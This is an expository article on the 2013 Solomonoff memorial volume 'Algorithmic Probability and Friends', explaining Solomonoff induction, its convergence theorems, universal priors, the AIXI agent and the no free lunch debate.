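# Algorithmic Probability and Friends: the Solomonoff memorial volume of 2013

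## The conference, the book and Solomonoff's idea

*Algorithmic Probability and Friends* (2013) is a volume of papers on prediction, probability and machine intelligence, published by Springer in memory of the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009). Solomonoff founded a theory of prediction in which every computer program that could have produced the data is a hypothesis, and shorter programs get more weight. The papers come from a conference held at Monash University's Clayton campus in Melbourne from 30 November to 2 December 2011, the year Solomonoff would have turned 85. David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash, chaired the programme and edited the book.

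The organisers received 40 submissions and accepted 30 as long papers and one as a short paper. They rejected only nine, so a place in the book is weak evidence of a paper's quality. The other four of the 35 chapters are three invited papers and an introduction by Dowe. The invited authors were Grace Solomonoff, Ray's widow; Leonid Levin of Boston University; and Ming Li of the University of Waterloo. More than 40 delegates attended, from more than 15 countries according to Monash University's news item *Pioneer of machine learning celebrated*. The programme committee included Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. McCarthy died five weeks before the meeting opened.

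### Ray Solomonoff

Solomonoff grew up in Cleveland, Ohio, the son of Jewish emigrants from the Russian empire. In *Ray Solomonoff and the New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff dates his central interest to about 1942, when he was 16 and began to wonder whether there was a general technique for solving all problems. After serving in the Navy, he studied at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught him probability. Carnap wanted to express the logic of science in an exact formal language but had trouble deciding which language to use. Solomonoff eventually chose the language of computer programs.

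He came to that choice through the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where McCarthy gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. Most of the programs that grew out of Dartmouth reasoned by logic, but Solomonoff brought a paper on machines that learn from examples, and he argued for probability then and for decades afterwards. Minsky and McCarthy also introduced him to Alan Turing's work on universal machines. In February 1960, while working for a small company that studied information retrieval, he set out his theory in a technical report. He published a fuller version in two journal papers in 1964.

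The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published part of the same idea in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin did so in 1966. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness. Kolmogorov acknowledged in print that Solomonoff had made the basic discovery independently, and called the two discoveries simultaneous, although Solomonoff's first report was by then five years old. Grace Solomonoff writes as an affectionate witness, but the dates support her claim that her husband was first. He spent most of his career without an academic post, and from 1970 ran a one-man company, Oxbridge Research.

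### Prediction from random programs

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run. Solomonoff's theory uses one that reads its program from an input tape, one bit at a time and never backwards, and writes its results on an output tape without erasing anything. It also has a work tape with unlimited storage. The universal machine that a theorist picks for measuring program lengths is called the reference machine.

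Suppose someone has observed a string of bits, x, and wants to predict the next bits. Each program that makes the machine print x and then continue printing is a hypothesis about where the data came from, and the bits printed after x are its forecast. Infinitely many programs do this, and their forecasts differ, so the forecaster needs to weight them.

Solomonoff's weights come from tossing a fair coin to decide each bit on the input tape. The chance that the first ten tosses spell out a particular ten-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. For a particular 20-bit program it is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the ten-bit program gets 1,024 times as much weight. Marcus Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) reaches the same weights by counting. It treats all strings of, say, 30 bits as equally likely. The ten-bit program begins 1,048,576 of them, because the remaining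 20 bits can be anything, while the 20-bit program begins only 1,024. At this stage, the preference for simplicity follows from treating all long strings alike and letting the machine interpret them, and is not added by hand.

Adding up the weights gives the Solomonoff prior, or algorithmic probability, of x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum runs over every program whose output begins with x, except those that only add bits to a program already in the sum. M(x) is thus the probability that the reference machine, fed random bits, prints something beginning with x. In the 1960 report Solomonoff started from the shortest description alone, in the spirit of Occam's razor, and then argued that the other descriptions deserved some weight too. This matches the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

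The probability that the next bit is b, given x, is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), where xb means x with b added at the end. Prediction by this ratio is called Solomonoff induction. In an artificial case, only two programs print x: a ten-bit program that prints 0 next and a 20-bit program that prints 1 next. The probability of 0 is then 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. It would take 1,024 different 20-bit programs, all printing 1 next, to equal the weight of the ten-bit program. If the next bit turns out to be 1, the ten-bit program is permanently ruled out and the 20-bit program has all the remaining weight.

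Every program in the sum is deterministic, but the method can also handle random data. For a run of tosses of a biased coin, a program can consist of a short decoding routine followed by the results in compressed form. Hutter shows that a mixture that also includes probabilistic hypotheses, with suitable weights, agrees with M up to a constant factor. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities whose total may be less than one.

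The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of tosses can produce them. M differs from K in that it is a sum over all the programs that produce the string, not just the shortest.

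K and M both depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine alters K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because a fixed translator program can make one machine imitate the other. This invariance is one of the foundations of the subject, but the constant can be large. A translator of 200 bits can shift K by 200 bits and M by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for data shorter than a typical translator. He proposes putting everything already known in front of the new data, so that the string is no longer short.

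Nobody can compute M(x) exactly, either. A computer could run all programs in rotation, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever another program's output began with x. The running total would rise towards M(x), but no procedure can tell how much is still missing, since a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x. Forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a ratio of two rising totals and can drift in either direction. Grace Solomonoff records that Solomonoff called incomputability "not a bug, it's a feature". He reasoned that any computable method leaves some descriptions out of its search for ever, whereas his at least included them as possibilities. That is a fair defence of M as a standard for judging other methods, but it is less help to someone who needs a forecast.

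### The convergence theorem

The main reason to take the standard seriously is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. It rests on a property of the prior M called dominance. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) restates it, for every computable probability distribution μ, M gives each string at least a fixed positive fraction of its probability under μ. The fraction shrinks as μ becomes more complex, roughly as 2⁻ᵏ for a distribution that takes k bits to program.

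The argument is short when the data involve no chance. Suppose a k-bit program prints the entire infinite sequence. That program alone always contributes 2⁻ᵏ to M, so M never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. M of the data so far is also at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor assigned to the bits that actually came. That product therefore never falls below 2⁻ᵏ either, so it cannot contain many factors well below one. For any probability p, the error 1 − p is at most −ln p, so the errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most k ln 2. This is about 0.69k, or about 69 for a sequence with a 100-bit program.

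When the data do involve chance, the theorem bounds the gap between the true probability of the next bit and the predicted one. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states that if a k-bit program computes the true distribution, the expected sum of the squared gaps over all time is at most k ln √2 plus a constant. For k = 100, the bound is about 35 before adding the constant. Ignoring the constant, the prediction is off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence runs. Dowe calls the result "currently under-appreciated" and thinks statisticians and econometricians should take it up.

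The result is strong because it assumes only that the source is computable. Hutter relaxes even this assumption by showing that if a simple computable mixture of models predicts a source well, M does nearly as well, whether or not the source is computable. But the bound limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of a million bits. The theorem allows hundreds of thousands of errors, although anybody would expect the same picture again after seeing it once or twice. A later bound counts only the complexity that remains once the data are known, which reduces this number to a small constant.

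Often only some of the bits matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine training a program to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but the data consist of films with labels attached, and any realistic distribution over films is very complex, so k is huge and the classical bound is almost useless for the labels. They prove that for some computable patterns the total error on the bits that the pattern fixes grows without limit, though slowly. The sum of squared errors on those bits, however, stays finite. For classification rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, it is at most on the order of k³ log⁴ k, where k is now the length of the rule alone.

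M cannot be computed, so a practical system can only approximate it, and even a small shortfall can greatly weaken the error guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor, such as a trained neural network, whose expected total loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture by η bits. For a source of complexity K, the bound on its squared error rises from the order of K to the order of K + η·2ᴷ, and they show that for infinitely many sources the extra term is unavoidable in the worst case. With K = 30 and a shortfall of a millionth of a bit, this term is more than 1,000. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weight, the extra error is only of the order of η. A good approximation can therefore do well on most of the sources it is used on but very badly on rare, complicated ones.

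### What the chapters cover

The volume covers much more than this theory. One group of chapters applies the idea of a shortest description to statistics, mostly through minimum message length, a method that picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest message stating first the hypothesis and then the data. Enes Makalic and Daniel Schmidt use it on the Behrens–Fisher problem, comparing the averages of two normal populations whose variances are unknown and may differ. Bing Hu and colleagues use a closely related method, minimum description length, to find how many distinct levels and separate pieces a time series needs. Solomonoff's posthumous paper with Elias Saleeby applies algorithmic probability to models that predict each value in a series from earlier ones.

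A second group of papers covers philosophy and cognition. Nir Fresco compares several accounts of what it takes for a physical object to compute and finds that they impose different requirements. He argues that the thesis "the mind is a computer" therefore has no definite meaning until its defender picks one of these accounts. Jean-Louis Dessalles writes on simplicity and relevance.

The chapters on machine intelligence include a test by Shane Legg and Joel Veness that scores agents on randomly sampled programs. Özkural (2013) makes the strongest claim in *Diverse consequences of algorithmic probability*, proposing that Solomonoff in effect gave artificial intelligence its axioms. This seems too strong a claim for a theory of prediction, which does not specify how a machine should act on its forecasts. Dowe is more careful and credits Solomonoff with the part of intelligence that concerns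 prediction.

J. Storrs Hall's *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (2013) revisits a forecast from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff listed seven milestones: the Dartmouth meeting (A), a general theory of problem solving (B), a machine that improves itself (C), one that can read almost any English text and use what it reads (D), one with roughly human problem-solving capacity (E), and machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists (F) and far beyond it (G). He allowed between one and 50 years for B, five or ten more for C and D, and a few more for E. He also wrote equations in which artificial researchers make computing cheaper and cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, so that their number becomes infinite at a finite date. His figures put that date around 2036, though he warned that such infinities usually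 mean the equations have broken down. Hall judged that only A had happened. He expected B to come late, because engineers had built steam engines for a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and he thought a program that learns from human writing might arrive within a decade or else in the 2020s. As of 2026, Hall had the order right. Language models now learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, translate and program, while Li and Teng still describe the breadth of their abilities as incompletely understood. Hall's boldest forecast, economic growth of 70 to 100 per cent a year, was for the 2030s or 2040s and cannot be judged yet.

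The remaining group concerns the foundations of the universal prior. Douglas Campbell asks whether M's missing probability is a defect or a virtue. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter examine whether different definitions of the prior agree. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) takes its definitions and notation from their chapter. Hutter co-wrote two other chapters. In one, he and Sunehag look for principles that lead to Solomonoff induction and to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which chooses actions as well as making predictions. In the other, he and Tor Lattimore ask whether a preference for simplicity can still be justified given the no free lunch theorems.

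## Which priors are universal, and what leads to AIXI

Solomonoff's convergence theorem uses only one property of his prior, dominance, which other assignments of probability share. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) compares three definitions of a universal prior. All three concern semimeasures that, like M, a computer can approximate with estimates that rise towards the right value.

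A Solomonoff prior is M for some universal Turing machine. Each machine has its own, so there is a whole class of them. A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all the semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, … that a computer can approximate from below:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

Every weight wᵢ is positive, the weights add up to at most one, and a computer can also approximate them from below. Leonid Levin introduced this construction. To be universally dominant, a semimeasure δ that is approximable from below only needs to have, for each semimeasure μ of the same kind, a constant c > 0 such that δ(x) ≥ cμ(x) for every string x.

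Mathematicians already knew that Solomonoff priors and universal mixtures agree up to constant factors, and textbooks often use the two interchangeably. Wood and colleagues prove that the two classes are identical. A universal machine works from a list of all machines T₁, T₂, …, with a code word for each. Any program that makes it print something consists of a code word for some Tᵢ followed by an input for Tᵢ. If the code word has nᵢ bits, random bits begin with it with probability 2^(−nᵢ), and from then on the universal machine behaves exactly like Tᵢ fed random bits. Therefore

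M(x) = Σ 2^(−nᵢ) λᵢ(x)

where λᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, fed random bits, prints something beginning with x. The λᵢ include every semimeasure that a computer can approximate from below, and the weights add up to at most one because no code word is the beginning of another. So M is a universal mixture.

For the converse, the proof splits each weight of a given mixture into powers of one half and gives the corresponding machine a code word for each piece. A weight of 3/8, for instance, becomes a two-bit code word and a three-bit one. The universal machine built from these code words has the given mixture as its Solomonoff prior. The two differ only on the empty string, to which M assigns exactly one and a mixture always assigns less.

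The class of universally dominant semimeasures is strictly larger. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), and Wood and colleagues show that the missing share cannot be too small:

(M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1)) / M(x) ≥ c·2^(−K(ℓ(x)))

Here ℓ(x) is the number of bits in x, K(ℓ(x)) is the complexity of that number, and c is a positive constant that does not depend on x. The bound holds because any program whose output begins with x can be turned into one that prints x and stops. This requires adding a fixed instruction to stop after a given number of bits, along with the shortest code for ℓ(x), at the front of the program. The new program is longer than the old one by a constant plus K(ℓ(x)) bits, so the total weight of these new programs is at least the stated fraction of M(x).

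A dominant semimeasure need not have this gap. Given any dominant δ, we can halve its value on every string of two or more bits and assign 1/2 to each of the strings 0 and 1. Halving changes only the constants in the dominance inequality, so the result is still dominant. But the probabilities of the two possible first bits now sum to exactly one, which no Solomonoff prior allows. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, notes that a dominant semimeasure can agree with a fair coin on all strings up to any chosen finite length. The guarantee of convergence thus covers more priors than Solomonoff's construction produces. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra structure of a Solomonoff prior improves prediction.

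### A feature or a bug

The missing probability is the chance that the reference machine prints x and then nothing more, because it has halted or gone into an endless loop. Solomonoff considered this a defect and removed it by normalisation, dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step by their sum. Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, argues that Solomonoff should not have normalised.

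Campbell imagines a black box of unknown origin that stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. In one example, the string 010 has probability 0.6, while 0100 has 0.3 and 0101 has 0.1. After 010, the next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/6, and with probability 1/3 no symbol ever follows. Normalisation changes these to 3/4 for 0 and 1/4 for 1. That is reasonable if the forecaster knows the box will never stop, but Campbell points out that nobody knows this about any real source, since physics predicts that every source will eventually run down.

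Campbell's main argument is that M dominates computable distributions that may stop as well as those that run for ever, so its guarantee covers both, while Solomonoff's guarantee for the normalised prior covers only endless sources. He also borrows an example from Chris Wallace, the statistician who developed minimum message length. A process reports data on the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good forecaster who had seen enough of the list should be able to predict where it ends.

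Campbell also raises technical complaints, including that there are several rival ways to normalise and that a computer cannot approximate the normalised prior even from below. The second complaint is correct but matters little. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that forecasts from M cannot be approximated from below either. They also note that the normalised prior keeps its dominance and predicts endless sequences just as well. Campbell's argument from coverage is stronger, because a forecaster who is unsure whether a source will stop needs a probability for its stopping. That probability is hard to learn, however, when the earlier data give no sign of the end, since each source stops at most once.

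### Four principles

Dominance explains why a universal prior predicts well, but not why a rational forecaster should use one. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) try to derive the whole method from requirements on an agent's outward behaviour. In their setup, a hidden program on the reference machine generates a sequence, and the agent has to guess which program it is. If the agent guesses program i and the true program is j, it receives a reward Rᵢⱼ.

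The computability principle determines the alternatives by requiring the agent's guess to be a program. Wood and colleagues proved that a Solomonoff prior over deterministic programs is also a mixture that includes random sources, so the principle does not rule out chance.

Rationality means accepting and rejecting bets consistently. The agent must have a verdict on every bet, and it may accept a bet only if it may reject the reverse bet. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets must be acceptable. The agent may accept any bet that cannot lose, and it must accept one that is certain to win. From these axioms Sunehag and Hutter prove that there are numbers pⱼ ≥ 0, with a finite sum, such that the agent accepts a bet paying rⱼ in case j whenever Σ pⱼrⱼ is positive and rejects it whenever the sum is negative. A flat surface separates the acceptable bets from the rest, and the pⱼ describe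 its slope. For example, an agent that is indifferent to a bet that wins 1 in case A and loses 3 in case B is treating A as three times as likely as B. Without the rationality principle, an agent could always choose the same very short program, whatever the rewards.

The theorem assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero further down the list of programs. Sunehag and Hutter admit that this is somewhat restrictive, and it is hard to see why a program's place on a list should limit what is at stake. In a companion paper, *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), they examine bets that are bounded but need not shrink. The agent still has beliefs of a kind, but these may no longer take the form of a probability for each case. One agent that satisfies all the axioms judges bets by their average payoff along the infinite list. It gives every case probability zero, so it would accept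 a bet that loses a million dollars in each of the first million cases and wins a cent in all the others. To exclude such agents, they add a monotonicity axiom, which requires the verdict on an infinite bet to match the verdicts on its finite beginnings once these are long enough. This restores ordinary probabilities by forbidding the agent to care about the far end of the list, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

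The principle of indifference fixes the initial probabilities by requiring that, before any data arrive, the choice between programs depend only on their lengths and the rewards. Without this principle, an agent could start from any beliefs.

Time consistency requires that an observation not change the agent's choice if that choice agrees with the observation and the rewards are the same. The surviving hypotheses then keep their relative weights, which is ordinary conditioning. Without time consistency, the agent could retroactively change its initial beliefs.

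### Carrots, apples and oranges

The indifference principle is the weakest of the four because it yields probabilities only after somebody has chosen a code. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, a closed box contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. One code first separates vegetables from fruit, so that 0 means carrot, 10 means apple and 11 means orange. Treating each binary choice as even gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. Another code uses a three-letter alphabet, with one letter for each object, and gives each object 1/3. The probability that the box contains a fruit is therefore 1/2 under the first code and 2/3 under the second, although the agent knows equally little in both cases.

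Sunehag and Hutter's remedy is to use a universal machine as the code, since its weights dominate those from any other computable code. This limits the disagreement between codes, but a universal machine can still be biased towards a particular thing, such as carrots.

Sterkenburg identifies a deeper problem by replacing the fair coin that supplies the machine's input with any other computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 35 per cent and a program of ten 0s one in ten billion, so programs of equal length no longer count equally. Yet Sterkenburg proves that the class of priors obtained from all universal machines compatible with the new source is exactly the same as before. Any Solomonoff prior can therefore come from weighting programs of the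 same length equally on one machine or very unequally on another. This weakens the suggestion that a preference for simplicity follows from treating all long strings alike, since the equal treatment is a feature of one way of generating the prior and not of the prior itself.

### From sequences to environments

To get from prediction to action, Sunehag and Hutter replace sequences with environments. An environment is a program that takes in the agent's actions one at a time and responds to each with a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Instead of guessing a sequence, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives its next action for every possible history. With a weight for each environment ν, the rationality theorem tells it to choose the policy π that maximises

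Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν, usually with later rewards counting for less. This is AIXI. After each percept it reweights the environments by conditioning, as time consistency requires.

AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. Suppose it has 100 pulls to divide between two levers. The left lever always pays 0.5. With probability 0.1, the right lever always pays 1; otherwise it always pays nothing. Pulling only the left lever earns 50. Trying the right one first, and returning to the left if it pays nothing, earns 54.55 on average, so AIXI tries it. With only five pulls, the figures are 2.5 and 2.3, so AIXI pulls only the left lever.

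The gap in the prior also affects AIXI, because some environments may stop responding. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own chance of death. They prove that, for an agent maximising reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. This is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, but the best if they range from −1 to 0. An agent that knows its environment will therefore choose certain death when all other rewards are negative. In most models of reinforcement learning, by contrast, subtracting one from every reward would not change behaviour.

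Survival also makes AIXI more confident that it is safe. If two hypotheses differ only in that one gives a 10 per cent risk of death at each step and the other gives none, surviving 50 steps reduces the weight of the risky one, relative to the safe one, to about half a per cent of its starting value.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then values a policy by its worst case over all ways of filling in the missing probability. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same values as before.

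In other cases the interpretation can change the decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If an ending is read as death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it is read as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, since that is the smallest possible reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so it is the better one. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, so neither reading is well founded yet.

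### Bad reference machines

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, states precisely in what sense AIXI is optimal. No other agent earns more reward on average across environments weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment. The reference machine determines those weights, so the strength of the claim depends on which machine is chosen.

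The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction in the long run, because a different machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their first theorem shows that, for any m, there is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine that defines this prior uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's first m actions. Since those bits are random, the percepts no longer depend on what the agent does.

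Their second theorem, on what they call the dogmatic prior, is more damaging. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and π's expected future reward under ξ is above ε.

The construction is ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. The environment ν behaves like ξ while the agent follows π, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from π. An agent that follows π sees the same percepts under ν and ξ, so no experience can reduce the weight of ν relative to ξ. With ε = 0.01, the expected value of leaving π is below 0.01, so AIXI leaves only when the expected value of following π is also close to zero. In the example of the levers, this is like a strong prior belief that touching the right lever stops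 all reward, so AIXI never touches it and never learns whether the belief is true.

It follows that for any computable policy, some universal prior brings AIXI's expected reward within ε of that policy's in every environment. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. With a suitably dogmatic prior, AIXI copies this policy and scores 1/3, while random guessing scores 1/2. If the agent looks only one step ahead, however, later punishment does not affect its choices, and AIXI does succeed at prediction.

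Leike and Hutter also examine the other senses in which earlier work had called AIXI optimal. One was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class containing all the environments that AIXI considers. For any policy and supposedly better rival, some environment gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever after the two first act differently, and gives the rival 0. The other claim, that AIXI has the highest average reward under its own prior, holds only relative to the chosen machine. Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depend on that choice.

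Laurent Orseau had already shown in 2010 that AIXI does not come to act optimally in the long run in every computable environment, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why. Adding deliberate exploration helps. BayesExp, an exploring agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, approaches the best achievable reward on average over time with any reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard either, because BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and an agent can meet the standard by walking into a trap where its actions no longer matter.

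AIXI's predictions still converge. With probability one, its estimate of the future reward from its own policy approaches the true value while it follows that policy. This guarantee covers only what AIXI does. If it never takes an action, it may never get evidence against a wrong belief about that action, whereas a wrong forecast of the next bit is tested one step later. Solomonoff's convergence theorem therefore carries over to AIXI as a result about prediction, but does not guarantee that AIXI acts well.

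Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which makes it hard to solve the problem by excluding unnatural ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stable set of weights he sought does not exist. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Somebody would still have to choose the standard machine, and by Leike and Hutter's figures the requirement would hardly exclude dogmatic machines. With ε = 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to simulate the standard one. The standard machine also needs only a short program to simulate a dogmatic machine that enforces a simple policy, such as doing nothing.

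Solomonoff did not want a neutral machine. He thought, as Campbell reports, that the choice of machine should express what the forecaster already knows about the source. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The selection of training data would then build in prior knowledge, as Solomonoff wanted the choice of machine to do. Both proposals give up the indifference principle, because the agent would begin with substantial beliefs about which environments are likely.

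## Whether preferring simplicity escapes the no free lunch theorems

Sunehag and Hutter's indifference principle treats programs of equal length alike. The no free lunch theorems rest on a more sweeping indifference, which treats all possible problems alike, and under it no method of learning does better than guessing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the theorem for classification. There is a finite set X of items, such as all images of a certain size, and a finite set Y of labels. An unknown function f gives each item its correct label. An algorithm sees the labels of some items, the training set, and has to guess the rest. Its loss is the share of these guesses that are wrong. If every possible f is equally likely, every algorithm has an expected loss of

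(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels this is 1/2.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the reason with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and found them all bad. The other two may both be bad, both be tasty, or be one of each in either order. Whatever an algorithm predicts for them, it gets both right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. The six bad bowls make no difference, because a uniform average gives each untried kind an even chance of being tasty whatever the others were like. By the same reasoning, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, a thousand years of blue skies would not make a green sky tomorrow any less likely.

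Solomonoff induction looks like a general-purpose learning algorithm, though many people have concluded that none can exist and that each field needs its own. Lattimore and Hutter explain this apparent conflict by the fact that Solomonoff induction does not treat all problems as equally likely.

### A small free lunch

Lattimore and Hutter weight each problem by the normalised Solomonoff prior of its list of labels. With two labels, 0 and 1, they prove that some algorithm has an expected loss below 1/2 if there are enough items and the training set contains all but a fixed number of them. If every training label is 1, their algorithm predicts 1 for the remaining items. Otherwise it always predicts whichever single label does better on average, which gives a loss of at most 1/2. The whole gain comes from the function that labels everything 1. A short program can print 1s for ever, so this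 function keeps at least a fixed positive weight however many items there are. The weight of the functions that fit the same training labels but then produce a 0 tends to zero as the number of items grows.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". The learner has to know nearly all the labels, and its advantage over guessing may be tiny. But a weighting does not guarantee even this much just by being non-uniform. They cite a 2001 proof by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley that all algorithms perform equally well under some non-uniform weightings.

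### The simplest labelling

Their more useful result concerns an algorithm that considers every labelling of X that agrees with the training labels, picks the least complex one and reads the missing labels off it. They measure the complexity of f by

KM(f;X) = −log₂ M(y;X)

where y is the list of correct labels and M(y;X) is its Solomonoff prior when the reference machine can also read the list of items. This is roughly the length of the shortest program that turns the items into their labels. A rule such as "the label is the item's last digit" has low complexity even if the items themselves are hard to describe.

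Let n be the number of items and θ the share of them in the training set. When θ is small, n is large and the items are easy to describe, the algorithm's loss is at most about

2·KM(f;X) / (nθ)

With a million items, a training set of 100,000 (θ = 0.1) and a rule of 1,000 bits, the bound is 2,000/100,000, or 2 per cent, which means at most 18,000 mistakes on the 900,000 unlabelled items. Guessing at random between two labels would produce about 450,000. With only 10,000 items and the same rule, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it doesn't limit the number of mistakes.

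The proof depends on choosing the training items at random. The algorithm agrees with every training label, so any item it gets wrong must lie outside the training set. Comparing the correct labels with the algorithm's labels therefore identifies some of the items that the coin tosses left out. In the example, describing both sets of labels takes at most about 2,000 bits, because the algorithm's labelling is never more complex than the correct one. Each mistake shortens the description of the selection by at least 0.15 bits. With more than about 13,000 mistakes, these savings would outweigh the 2,000 bits, and the whole description would be shorter than a random list allows. The simpler formula gives 18,000 because it is looser.

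These figures leave out the complexity of the items and three constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500. Two of the constants add to the 2,000 bits and could raise the bound from 2 to 3 per cent. The third allows for a training set that is not exactly a tenth of the items. If coin tosses determine the training set, this deviation grows with the square root of n rather than staying constant, but for a million items it is typically about 300, too few to matter. The complexity of the items could be enormous if they are photographs, but a second version of the bound replaces it with about 49 bits for a million items, plus another constant.

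Preferring simplicity can fail if the training set isn't chosen at random. In a small example, the items are the 16 four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first bit. If the training set is the first eight strings, all its labels are 0, and the simplest labelling is probably 0 for everything, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses choose the training set, it will almost certainly include strings from both halves, and the first-bit rule is likely to be the simplest that fits. With so few items, the choice of reference machine could change this result, but Lattimore and Hutter expect that problem to disappear above about 1,000 items on any natural machine. The guarantee depends on how the training set is chosen as well as on the simplicity of the rule.

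### Who has to justify the prior

David Wolpert, who proved some of the original theorems in the 1990s, argued that anyone who prefers a different weighting of problems must show that the true weighting suits their algorithm, because just as many weightings favour a rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform weighting needs a defence too. It amounts to assuming in advance that examples teach nothing, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms are equally good under it. But they add that critics who propose another distribution must also defend their choice, and they see little reason to think that any distribution governs which problems arise in the world. This objection applies directly to the free lunch under the Solomonoff prior.

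Lattimore and Hutter defend their bias as universal because it favours no type of structured problem over another. That is true only up to the choice of reference machine, which can give a particular structure a short or long description. The defence also doesn't address their much larger bias towards structured problems over unstructured ones. Fewer than one in 500,000 long binary strings have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Lattimore and Hutter consider the unstructured problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. This is a good reason not to work on them, but it isn't evidence that the next problem will have structure.

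The error bound is better supported than the free lunch because it assumes no distribution over problems. It holds for every f, though it is vacuous when f is complex. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend conditional guarantees like this one. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions, and argue that we should judge such algorithms relative to the model. One common method takes a list of candidate classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. With a million candidates and 10,000 randomly drawn examples, its expected error rate is within 2.6 percentage points of the best on the list. A method that picks the candidate with the most errors has an expected error rate near the worst on the list. The first method is therefore better justified, although the two do equally well under Wolpert's uniform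 average.

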